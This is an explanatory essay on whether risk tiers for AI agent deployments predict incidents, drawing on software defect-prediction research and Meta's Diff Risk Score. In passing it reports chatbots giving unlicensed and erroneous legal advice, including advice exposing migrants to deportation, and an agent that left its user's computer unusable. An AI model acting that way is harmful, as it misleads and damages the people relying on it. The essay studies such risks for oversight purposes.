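# Can capability-based risk tiers predict which AI agent deployments cause incidents?

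## Agents, risk tiers, incidents and what it means to predict

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, making payments or changing files. Organisations often sort agents into risk tiers, usually low, medium and high, before deploying them. An agent's tier sets how much human oversight it gets. A high-tier agent may need a person's approval for every payment, while a low-tier agent may run for weeks without anyone checking it. The tier depends mostly on what the agent can do and what it is allowed to access.

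This arrangement makes sense if incidents come mainly from agents in the high tier. Otherwise, reviewers spend their time on the wrong agents and let through the ones that cause harm. Only outcome data can show which is true, and collecting the right data requires careful definitions, because "agent", "risk" and "incident" each cover several things that differ in practice.

### The terms

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that reads photos of receipts, extracts the amounts and vendors, sorts the expenses and submits them through the employer's system. The post divides an agent into four parts: the model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools, and the environment in which it runs. A deployment is these four parts in one setting, together with the people who use or oversee the agent. The expense agent on a laptop inside a company network is therefore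 a different deployment from the same agent on an employee's own phone, where it can access different data and the stakes are different. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) assigns the risk tier to the deployment, which seems right because a tier for the model alone would be the same in both places.

Capability is what the model can do if it tries or is told to. The model behind the expense agent may be able to write software that breaks into a payroll system, and it has that capability even when it is only reading hotel bills. Permission is what the deployment allows the agent to read, change or trigger. Anthropic lets users set permissions for each action, so an agent might always be allowed to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation. Autonomy is how much the agent does between points of human involvement. The expense agent might ask before filing each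 claim, or file forty claims and report at the end.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. Their example is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy and can do almost nothing. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every step has little autonomy. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), high autonomy can place a system in a higher-risk tier than its capability scores alone would.

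An incident is an event in which an agent's action or output led to actual harm. In one example from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, an agent with remote access to its user's computer altered the system and left the machine unusable. The usual reference for the definition is an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss falls under property, so if the expense agent submits a hotel bill twice and the company pays twice, that is a small incident. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, as when a clerk spots the duplicate before the second payment. Perset and Aranda class near misses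 as "hazards", a wider group of events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

Exposure is the amount of agent activity over which someone counts incidents. The unit might be tool calls, conversations or agent-months (one agent running for one month). Three incidents in 100 agent-months is a rate 100 times higher than three incidents in 10,000 agent-months.

### Worst case, likelihood and expected loss

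A manager who puts an agent in the high tier may mean that the worst thing it could do is very bad, that an incident is likely, or that the expected loss is large. Expected loss is the probability of harm times its severity, summed over everything the agent does. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes risk from hazard. It splits a risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. A hazard is the same set without the probabilities. The ocean, for example, is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner. A tier based on the worst case describes the hazard and leaves out the deployment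 conditions that affect how likely harm is.

Expected loss puts the probabilities back. If *n* is the exposure, *p* the probability of each scenario per unit of exposure, and *x* the damage that scenario does, then:

expected loss = *n* × (*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + …)

Kaplan and Garrick distrusted measuring risk by multiplying probability by consequence, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can then get the same score. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. This is a good reason to record likelihood and severity separately, even if one later multiplies them.

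Suppose a very capable agent runs in a sealed sandbox, meaning a computer with no connection to anything outside it. In this invented example, the worst case is a failure of the seal, which would cost $100 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Now suppose a weak assistant that can search and read legal texts but cannot change anything gives legal advice to a million people a year, and one in 1,000 of them acts on bad advice and loses $2,000. No single loss comes anywhere near $100 million, but there are about 1,000 incidents a year and the expected loss is $2 million, 200 times that of the sandbox.

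Ranking by worst case therefore puts the sandboxed agent in the higher tier, while ranking by expected loss or by likelihood puts the legal assistant there. The expected-loss ranking is fragile because it depends on a guess about how much a sandbox breach would cost. At $20 billion, the two expected losses would be equal, and nobody has a record of past events that could show whether $100 million or $20 billion is closer to the truth. The likelihood ranking doesn't depend on that guess, but it does depend on the unit. The legal assistant's chance of an incident is 0.1% per conversation but close to 100% per year of deployment, so an assessor who pictures one typical conversation will call it safe.

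Even the worst case depends on whether the assessor assumes the sandbox will hold. If it does, the worst the agent can do is wreck a test machine. Kaplan and Garrick argued that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero, which gives an assessor some reason to consider what happens if the sandbox fails. But a tier based on that case mostly describes the model and hardly describes the deployment.

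The legal assistant is a realistic case. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal practice into test conversations and ran them through 23 chatbot models released since 2023. Of 26,910 responses, 58.4% did work that courts reserve for lawyers. Four attorneys read 40 of the transcripts and found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. Some of the immigration advice contained missteps that would make migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them. Nobody acted on any of this advice, so the audit measured hazards rather than incidents. It also gives a reason to distinguish capability from behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, from 2026, and Escher and colleagues link the difference to Anthropic's decision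 to drop a restriction on legal advice from its published principles for its models.

The likelihood of harm also depends on the users. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), people without a lawyer are the most likely to phrase a question in a way that leads the model to make a mistake, and the least able to notice a wrong answer. The same assistant in a law firm, where a lawyer checks what it writes, is a different deployment and is less likely to cause harm.

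A similar case occurred in New York City. In autumn 2023 the city began offering business owners a chatbot that answered questions about city rules. Reporters who tested it found that it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The city took it down in February 2026 (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). The reporters documented the chatbot's answers, but losses among people affected by them would be much harder to find, since a worker who loses tips has no reason to suspect a chatbot.

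Some scoring rules always rate a deployment like this as low risk. *Recursive Governance* (2026) calculates the score as 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool access, with maximums of 10 for impact, 5 for autonomy and 20 for tool access. A score below 15.2 means the lowest-risk tier. The paper's example of a read-only agent has 60 tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, and scores 9.2. Raising its impact to 10 gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, the highest possible score at an autonomy of 1. A legal assistant with that autonomy therefore lands in the lowest-risk tier however much harm its advice could do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) sorts by the likely consequences of failure and lists legal systems in its "critical" tier, so it would presumably put the same assistant at the top.

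Incident records can test only some of these readings. They can test a claim about likelihood and, if they include the size of each loss, a claim about expected loss. But a year without a disaster is very weak evidence about a tier based on the worst case, because the disaster was never assumed to be likely. Whether tiers predict incidents is a question about likelihood.

### Measuring a prediction

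In an invented example, a group of organisations assigns tiers to 10,000 deployments in January and finds by December that 100 of them have had at least one incident.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Low and medium tiers | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all deployments that end in an incident, is 1%. Recall, the share of incidents that came from the high tier, is 60% (60 of 100). Precision, the share of high-tier deployments that had an incident, is 6% (60 of 1,000), which is 6 times the base rate. The other tiers had 40 incidents in 9,000 deployments, or 0.44%, so the high tier's rate is 13.5 times theirs. Both multiples are correct, so readers who see high-tier agents described as "13 times riskier" need to know which comparison the writer chose.

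Simple accuracy is a poor measure here. Labeling every deployment low-risk would be right 99% of the time, compared with about 90% for the tiers in the table, but it would miss every incident, whereas the tiers correctly place some of the deployments that cause incidents in a higher-risk group.

At a precision of 6%, reviewers look at nearly 16 harmless deployments for each harmful one. Whether that is too many depends on how the harm from an incident compares with the effort of a review. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a similar trade-off for ovarian tumours. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. By the same reasoning, close oversight of the high tier is worthwhile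 if it prevents the incidents and if preventing one is worth more than 16 wasted reviews. That may well be true for payments, but probably not for calendar invitations.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks risky cases above safe ones. The common measure is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the share of incident-free deployments wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen deployment that had an incident scores higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives an area of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

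*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that, with only two classes, the area equals the average of recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of incident-free deployments that stayed out of the high tier. In the table that is 8,960 of 9,900, or 90.5%, so the area is (0.600 + 0.905) / 2, or about 0.75. The tiers rank 54% of the pairs correctly and 4% the wrong way round. The remaining 42% are ties, because both deployments sit in the same class. Each tie gets half credit, without which the area would be 0.54. Muschelli warns that the treatment of ties can change which of two predictors looks better, which matters when comparing a coarse set of tiers with a score that runs from 0 to 100. It is fairer to flag the same number of deployments with each method and count the incidents among them.

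The area does not depend on how common incidents are, but precision does. If incidents were ten times rarer and the tiers ranked deployments just as well, the area would stay at 0.75, but precision would fall from 6% to about 0.6%.

Calibration is how closely the stated incident rates match the observed ones. The label "high" has no rate attached, so nobody can check its calibration until someone assigns one. Suppose the organisations had stated expected rates of 60% for the high tier and 4.4% for the rest. Both figures are ten times too high, so they would have predicted 1,000 deployments with incidents when only 100 had one. The high tier still ranks above the rest, so every pair compares as before and the area under the curve is still 0.75. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues make the same point with their cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the area, but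 no patient would then qualify for advanced surgery.

Errors of this kind occur in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. The scores had almost identical areas under the ROC curve, 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the slightly higher area overstated the risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other selected 110.

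The measure an organisation needs depends on the decision it faces. Good discrimination is enough for choosing which deployments to review first, but the organisation needs roughly accurate incident rates to decide how many reviewers to hire or whether a deployment is safe enough to run.

### Why software changes are the comparison

Software engineers have faced a similar problem for much longer. They use change risk models, which are statistical models that estimate how likely a diff (one proposed change to a program's code) is to cause a failure. The model scores each diff before it goes live. Reviewers are scarce and cannot read every diff with equal care, so they can use the score to decide which ones need the most attention. If something breaks afterwards, engineers record the failure and can often trace it to the diff that caused it. For agents, the deployment corresponds to the diff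 and the incident to the failure, and the people who oversee agents are also scarce. Researchers have tested change risk models against recorded failures for more than two decades, so these models are the best available guide to how well a risk score can predict failures. The comparison is imperfect because a diff is fixed text, whereas a deployment keeps running, and its model, permissions and users can all change after someone has assigned the tier.

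## How well software change risk models predict failures

A change risk model learns from a large set of a project's old diffs, each labeled by whether it caused a failure and described by measurements that were available when its author submitted it. Researchers call this "just-in-time" defect prediction because authors get the score while they still remember the change.

### Building a model

The labels are the hard part. Programmers often notice a bug months after the diff that caused it, and the bug report rarely names that diff. Most researchers therefore use the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It works backwards from the repair, in three steps that Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, describe:

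1. Search the messages that programmers attach to their diffs for words such as "Fixed" or "Bug", or for a bug number.
2. Look up the number in the project's bug tracker to confirm that the diff really repaired a bug.
3. Find the lines that the repair changed, then use the version history to find the earlier diff that last touched each of them. That earlier diff gets the label "defect-inducing".

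Suppose a programmer writes a line in March that divides a restaurant bill by the number of guests. In June a user reports a crash when that number is zero, and in July a colleague repairs the line. The SZZ algorithm starts from the July repair, traces the repaired line back to the March diff, and labels that diff as bug-introducing.

SZZ mislabels diffs when the repair changes different lines from the ones that caused the failure. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diff that moves a file to another folder without editing it. A second file still refers to the old location, so the program no longer compiles. The natural repair is to correct that reference. SZZ would then label the diff that first wrote the reference as faulty, although the reference was correct at the time, and label the move as clean.

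Next come the features, which are the measurements the model uses. Kamei and colleagues computed 14 of them, in five families.

| Family | What it measures | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Subsystems, folders and files touched, and how evenly the edits fall across files | The author has more places to keep track of |
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, length of the files beforehand | More new code leaves more room for mistakes |
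| Purpose | Whether the diff repairs a bug | Files that had bugs before tend to have more |
| History | How many people changed these files before, how recently, and in how many separate diffs | Busy files with many authors are harder to change safely |
| Experience | The author's earlier diffs in total, recently, and in the same subsystem | Newcomers may know the code less well |

Most of these are simple counts. The evenness of the edits is an entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of edited lines in file *k*. A diff that edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files (log₂ 3, or 1.58) gives 0.92, which is close to perfectly even. With 58 lines in one file and one in each of the other two, the result would be 0.15.

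The third stage is to fit a classifier. Kamei and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability between 0 and 1, and they flagged every diff above 0.5. Because bad diffs were rare, they randomly deleted clean ones from the training data until there were equal numbers of both. This keeps the model from classifying every diff as clean. But half of the diffs in the training data are then bad, so the model's output is useful for ranking diffs and shouldn't be read as a real failure rate.

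The model has to score diffs it hasn't seen. Researchers usually test this with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data at random into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set.

### What the main studies found

In 2000, Mockus and Weiss published the first well-known model for predicting which software changes would cause failures, using changes to the software of the 5ESS telephone switch. They scored groups of related changes by spread, size, duration, purpose and the programmers' experience. According to Kamei and colleagues, risk rose with the number of subsystems touched and fell with experience. Because Mockus and Weiss studied only one system, they couldn't show whether the approach would work elsewhere.

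Kamei and colleagues, including Mockus, therefore studied more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. On average, their models had 68% accuracy, 64% recall and 34% precision. Accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for the agent tiers, because calling every change in the open-source projects clean would have been right about 80% of the time. The average open-source project received 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were bad. The model flagged 3.4 a day, of which 1.3 were bad. By checking only the flagged changes, reviewers would have caught two thirds of the bad ones with about two wasted reviews a day, which most teams could accept.

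That calculation counts every review as equal work, but a 2,000-line diff takes much longer to read than a 20-line one. Kamei and colleagues also measured effort by the number of modified lines and asked how many bad changes a team would find if it could read only 20% of those lines. Reading in order of predicted risk found 5% of the bad changes in open-source projects and 8% in commercial ones, while reading at random would have found 20%. The diffs rated riskiest tended to be the largest, so a handful of them contained all the lines the team could read.

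They then trained a second model to predict bad changes per modified line, which found 28% of the bad changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, or 35% overall. It does better because small diffs can contain more bad changes per line read. Suppose a 1,000-line diff has a 60% chance of being bad and fifty 20-line diffs each have a 5% chance. Reading the large diff would find 0.6 bad changes on average, and reading the same number of lines in small diffs would find 2.5. In Mozilla, though, the second model did worse than random reading. For a team with limited time, 35% is a fairer summary of the gain than the much higher 64% recall.

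In *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes*, Shihab, Hassan and colleagues (2012) asked programmers to judge the risk themselves. For a year, more than 450 developers at Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, could label each change as risky or not risky when they submitted it. "Risky" meant it needed extra review or testing. The developers labeled about 40% of their changes, which left over 7,000 for the study.

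Teams given the same instruction labelled changes differently. Teams that worked on applications rarely marked a change as risky unless it was large, while the user-interface team marked changes of any size that might affect other parts of the code. Compared with random guessing, a general model of the labels was 1.32 times as precise, with 59% recall, and separate models for the ten most active developers were 1.87 times as precise on average, with 68% recall. These figures measure how well the models matched developers' judgement, which may have been wrong.

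Shihab and colleagues found that 3.1% of the changes developers marked "not risky" introduced a bug, which they call a high level of accuracy. But they couldn't publish the bug rate for all changes, which is needed to judge the label. An overall rate of 10% would mean the developers were good judges of risk, while 3.5% would make the label nearly worthless. They also didn't check the "risky" changes, because those had received extra scrutiny and some had probably been fixed before release.

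Among the changes that developers rated "not risky" but that introduced a bug, 70.8% had related changes, meaning that they depended on someone else's recent work or needed others to change something too. The share was 7.4% among those that didn't introduce a bug. Since 3.1% of all "not risky" changes introduced a bug, these figures imply that about 23% of those with related changes did so, against about 1% of the rest. If developers logged the related changes when they submitted their work, and not after the bug appeared, checking for them would have helped developers judge risk much better.

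Research at Microsoft added ownership, or how programmers divide the work on a piece of code. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied the program files that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted each file's "minor" contributors, those who made less than 5% of its changes. Files with many minor contributors, or without one dominant owner, had more failures before and after release. Removing the minor contributors' work from the data made a prediction model much worse.

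*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) repeated the work on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows, using single source files and folders. Models that used only ownership to identify files with bugs had a median precision of 0.74 and a median recall of 0.38. For folders, the figures were 0.76 and 0.60. A comparison model that used only the number of edits did far worse. The results are strong evidence that ownership and bugs are correlated. However, the study measured both over the same release and tested the models on other files from that release, so it did not test whether ownership predicts later bugs.

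The effect of ownership is also weaker outside Microsoft. In *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015) found that ownership mattered less in seven open-source projects than the amount of code, the number of modifications or the number of developers. In *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues found that bursts of repeated changes to the same component predicted defects in Windows Vista with precision and recall above 90%. But Kamei and colleagues note that this pattern did not hold in open-source systems, perhaps because a burst means more in a company that freezes its code before each release.

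### Size and the small, dangerous change

The most common features in these studies are the number of lines added, the number of files touched and the past bugs in those files, with size the most persistent. LApredict, a model that uses little more than the number of added lines, had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.750 when Hesamolhokama and colleagues ran it on 11 Apache projects. Their own model, which keeps a map of the whole project and its history, reached 0.809. This is a real gain, but counting lines accounts for most of the improvement over chance (0.5).

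Larger diffs are more likely to contain a bug because they have more lines that could contain one. If every added line has a 0.1% chance of containing a bug, a 10-line diff has a 1% chance of containing at least one and a 500-line diff has a 39% chance. SZZ may exaggerate the difference because it traces each repair to the diff that last changed the repaired lines. A diff that adds 500 lines gives later repairs many more lines to touch, so SZZ is more likely to trace repairs to it, including repairs of bugs it didn't introduce.

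Features that seem to measure something else can also be largely measures of size. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) examines how long lines of code survive, which is a different outcome from failure, but the same problem arose. In an early version, the variety of characters in a line seemed to protect it strongly from deletion (p < 10⁻¹³⁰). A reader pointed out that longer lines have room for more different characters. Length explained 75% of the variation in the feature, and the remaining variation had no effect.

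The size of a change is different from the size of the program it belongs to. Graves, Karr and colleagues (2000) used only information available on 31 March 1994 to predict the faults that appeared in a system over the next two years. Once they accounted for how often programmers had changed a module, its number of lines didn't improve the predictions, so long, old code that nobody changes is fairly safe.

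A score that depends on size will miss small changes that do serious damage. Kamei and colleagues found that the bad changes their models missed tended to touch few files. Small changes are not especially safe either. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Zeller cites Purushothaman and Perry's finding that 4% of one-line changes introduce new errors. A model that counts lines would give almost the same score to a one-line edit to a button's colour and a one-line edit to a password check, and it would score the file move that broke the build close to zero.

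None of these studies show how much harm the missed changes did. Kamei and colleagues weighted every defect equally because the severity ratings in bug trackers are unreliable. The changes flagged by a model with 64% recall could therefore account for 64% of the damage, or much less if the worst failures come from small edits to critical code. This matters for companies such as Meta and Amazon, which use risk scores to decide how much review a change gets.

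For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of size is exposure. An agent that makes 10,000 tool calls has more chances to cause an incident than one that makes ten, even if each call is less dangerous. A tier that ignores exposure may leave out the strongest predictor. But if high-tier agents simply do more work, the tier will seem to predict incidents even though it provides no information about how dangerous each action is.

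### How far to trust the figures

Kamei and colleagues found that 5% of changes in Mozilla were bad, while an earlier study by Kim and colleagues put the figure at 29.9%. The two studies used different samples, but Kamei and colleagues attribute the gap to labelling, because they required each repair to match a report in the bug tracker and Kim and colleagues did not. Precision figures from different studies are hard to compare when the definition of a failure can change the base rate by a factor of six. Moved and edited lines cause further labelling errors, because the version history attributes a line to the last person who changed it, even if they only renamed a variable.

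Some bugs also stay hidden for months or years. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) points out that code containing such a bug counts as clean until someone fixes the bug, so the newest data always look better than they are. The best remedy is to investigate failures by hand, as engineers did for one of the commercial projects in the Kamei study, but this takes a lot of work. It is easier to delay the labels, as Hesamolhokama and colleagues did by withholding each one from the model until 50 more changes had arrived. In Camel, their busiest project, that takes about ten days on average, which is far too short for a bug that stays hidden for a year.

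Splitting data randomly into training and test sets can give a model information it wouldn't have when predicting real failures. Suppose a programmer submits ten diffs in one week for a feature that turns out to be faulty. A random split will probably put nine of them in the training data and one in the test data, so the training data nearly reveals the outcome of the tenth. The model may also train on changes made in 2012 and then be tested on failures from 2010. Kamei and colleagues and Shihab and colleagues both used random splits.

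The remedy is to train on older changes and test on newer ones. Hesamolhokama and colleagues compared the approaches on their 11 projects, and the table shows the average area under the ROC curve.

| Model | Random split | Time order, model fixed | Time order, model updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.754 | 0.706 | 0.716 |
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.768 |
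| LApredict (lines added) | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.750 |

Random splits inflated the first two models' scores by about 0.05 and 0.06 compared with the fixed test. They did not inflate LApredict's score, probably because a model that relies on one feature can memorise very little. Kamei and colleagues reported an average area under the curve of 0.73. If random splits inflated their logistic regression's score by the same amount, the corrected figure is around 0.68, still clearly better than chance.

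A model's measured performance can depend on how the data are split into training and test sets. Gurov tried to predict which lines programmers would remove in 120 repositories. When the training and test lines came from different files, the model ranked 71% of pairs within a project correctly. When it was trained on past data and tested on later data, the figure fell to 61%. An earlier classifier had reached an area under the curve of 0.92 because lines from the same commit (a diff that has become part of the project) appeared in both the training and the test data.

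Some researchers test models on sets of changes with a much higher share of bad ones than real projects have. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) found that the performance of models for detecting changes that introduce security holes fell significantly when they had to classify every commit in a project. Precision falls as bad changes become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. A model with 70% recall that wrongly flags 20% of clean changes has a precision of 78% if half of all changes are bad, but 3.4% if 1% are.

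The probabilities these models give can be far from the actual rate of bad changes. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, tested three models on two open-source projects, Qt and OpenStack. They grouped the predictions by stated probability, compared each group's average with its observed rate of bad changes, and averaged the gaps. DeepJIT, a neural network, was off by 35 percentage points on OpenStack. Only about 13% of the changes in that dataset were bad, so DeepJIT must have mostly overstated the risk. LApredict was off by 9 points on OpenStack and 3 on Qt. A standard correction, which refits the probabilities on separate data, helped the worst models considerably and LApredict very little. DeepJIT's uncorrected probabilities are therefore too inaccurate to use when deciding how many reviewers to hire.

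A model trained on one software project can predict poorly on another because the same feature can raise risk in one and lower it in the other. In the Kamei study, having many previous developers raised the risk in three of the five commercial projects and lowered it in two of the six open-source ones. Changes by more experienced authors were less risky in three open-source projects but riskier in two, possibly because experienced people get the difficult work. The best cut-off also varies between projects. Hesamolhokama and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best for Hive and 0.75 for Flink.

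Pooling projects can make a model look more accurate than it is. When Gurov compared lines from all projects together, the forward-looking model of code removal ranked 63% of pairs correctly. Within a single project it ranked 55% correctly, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Much of its apparent accuracy came from differences in how much code each project removed. A test of agent tiers across many organisations could mislead in the same way if careless organisations had both more high-tier agents and more incidents.

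Change risk models can become less accurate as projects change, because the kinds of mistakes people make in them change too. Hesamolhokama and colleagues cite McIntosh and Kamei (2018) for the finding that the properties of bad changes shift over time. The last two columns of the table show that regular retraining helps most models. In Zeppelin, one of the smaller Apache projects, retraining a version of Hesamolhokama and colleagues' model every 200 changes instead of every 25 lowered its macro-F1 by 0.168. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall for both bad and clean changes.

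The older claims have partly held up. Models still rank risky changes above safe ones when tested on changes made after those they were trained on, and a decade of more elaborate methods has modestly improved the ranking. The older precision figures apply only where failures are as common as they were in the original data.

### What made prediction possible

Software projects suit this kind of prediction unusually well, partly because they provide so many failures to learn from. The average open-source project in the Kamei study produced 1.9 bad changes a day, or nearly 700 a year. The hypothetical group of organisations in the previous section, with 10,000 agent deployments, had 100 deployments with incidents in a year, so it would need seven years to reach 700. Even with plenty of data, predictions can be imprecise when failures are rare. In the commercial project where only about 2.5%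 of changes were bad, precision was very low, though still more than 20% better than guessing.

Software failures can also be traced to the code changes that caused them. The SZZ algorithm does this, though with many mistakes. It relies on version control, which keeps every committed line with its author and date. An agent incident may involve the model, a permission, a misleading document and an inattentive user, but no standard record connects them.

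The features are also stable and easy to measure. A computer can count added lines the same way in every project and every year, without people having to agree on what the count means. An agent's tier, by contrast, usually depends on someone's judgement of what the agent could do. The developers in the Shihab study worked on one product at one company and shared one rule for judging risk, but they applied the rule so differently that a model could predict their answers well only if it included their names.

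## Risk scores that decide how much review a change gets

Most of the models in academic studies were never used to stop a change from going live, but Meta has used one this way since at least 2023. Its Diff Risk Score ranks code changes by how likely they are to cause a serious incident. The ranking determines whether a change can go live at once, has to wait or needs another reviewer. Agent tiers have the same purpose, but Meta fitted its score to past incidents.

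### The Diff Risk Score in 2024

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained the score to predict SEVs, Meta's name for severe faults that affect users. Meta investigates every SEV, and experts record what triggered it, including the diff if there was one. These labels should be much more reliable than those of the SZZ algorithm, which infers the faulty diff from a later repair. SEVs are much rarer than ordinary bugs. In the test data, which cover one part of Meta from July to early October 2023, 305 of about 181,000 diffs (0.17%) caused a SEV.

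The score only ranks diffs by risk. Meta turns the ranking into tiers by choosing what share of diffs to hold back at each of four levels. "Green" holds back nothing. The weekend level holds back the riskiest 5%, because fewer engineers are around to repair a fault. "Yellow", for periods when a fault would have a medium impact on users, holds back 10%, and "red", for periods such as Black Friday, holds back 50%. An engineer whose diff is held back can wait, rework it until the score drops, or ask a manager for an exception. A diff that is riskier than 80% of the others would be held back on Black Friday but not on an ordinary Saturday. The score estimates how likely a diff is to cause an incident, and people set the level according to how much harm an incident would do at the time. Many agent tiers combine these two judgements in one label.

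Abreu and colleagues compared several ways of producing the ranking. Meta's model at the time was a logistic regression with predictors such as the number of files touched, the author's number of earlier diffs, and whether an earlier SEV had involved the same file. It didn't use the content of the code, so a diff that only added a comment to a risky file could get a high score. The alternatives were language models that read the diff's title, test plan and code. The best one had 13 billion parameters and had already been trained on Meta's old diffs. The researchers trained it further on diffs, each followed by a 1 if it had caused a SEV and a 0 if it hadn't. A new diff's score is the probability that the model assigns to a 1.

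The researchers trained the models on diffs from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on later ones, which avoids the problems of a random split. The table shows the share of SEVs that came from the diffs each model would have held back.

| Level | Diffs held back | Logistic regression | Language model, not fine-tuned | Language model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 5% | 18.7% | 12.1% | 26.2% |
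| Yellow | 10% | 27.9% | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Red | 50% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 88.5% |

Holding back diffs at random would catch 5%, 10% and 50% of SEVs. The fine-tuned model caught about five times as many at the weekend level. The same language model did worse than the regression without fine-tuning, when only a small classifier was trained on top of it. A larger, 34-billion-parameter model that had not trained on old diffs also did worse than the smaller one after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model worked almost as well in a second part of Meta that had supplied none of its training data, catching 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of 160 SEVs.

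Precision is very low. At the weekend level, the best model would have held back about 9,050 diffs, of which 80 (one in 113) caused a SEV. At the red level, one in 335 held-back diffs caused a SEV. Meta can tolerate this because most held-back diffs only have to wait a few days. Each false alarm would be far more expensive for an organisation that gave every high-tier agent a full-time supervisor.

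These percentages come from replaying old data. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence of the score's effect in use, from the winter holiday period of 2023. Meta used to freeze much of its code over the holidays. With the score in place, it held back only 16% of diffs, and their authors got about a third of those through by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more diffs went live and the number of SEVs fell by 52%, so SEVs per diff fell by about two thirds. However, there was no comparison group, and Meta's code, staff and testing could all have changed between the two winters.

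According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), engineers landed more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period in 2024 "with minimal production impact". This later claim is harder to assess because it doesn't include a count of SEVs. At the 2023 rates, 10,000 diffs would cause about four SEVs if they came from the safest half and about 17 if they were average, and "minimal" could describe either number.

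### Past incidents as a predictor

Before Meta had a model, managers in each area of the code asked an expert developer to list the folders where changes were most dangerous, and Meta held back diffs that touched them. Mockus and colleagues tested this rule on past data. It would have held back 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of SEVs, 1.4 times as many as random selection would catch. A simple model that scored files caught 56% while holding back the same number of diffs, and a model that scored whole diffs caught 60.8%.

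The experts were at some disadvantage because they could name only folders, which contain safe files as well as risky ones. The instruction to pick the "most important" code may also have led some of them to think about damage rather than likelihood. Still, they knew the code well, and a model with five predictors did much better.

The strongest of those predictors was whether a SEV-causing diff had touched the file before. Mockus and colleagues measured how much worse the model fitted when they left out each predictor. On their scale, the loss was 60,000 for past SEVs, 15,000 for belonging to a core service, 3,200 for the file's length and only 51 for the number of times people had changed it. Because the model already included the number of past changes, the predictive value of past SEVs probably doesn't just reflect that frequently changed files have had more chances to cause one. In the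 model for whole diffs, past SEVs again had the largest loss, at 488, compared with 91 for core services and 80 for the amount of code.

Diffs with more reviewers, and diffs to files with better test coverage, were also more likely to cause a SEV, presumably because engineers had added reviewers and tests where they expected trouble. These predictors don't make the ranking less accurate, but they make the model unsuitable as advice, since an engineer could lower a diff's score by asking for fewer reviewers. Meta therefore looked for substitute predictors that wouldn't suggest this.

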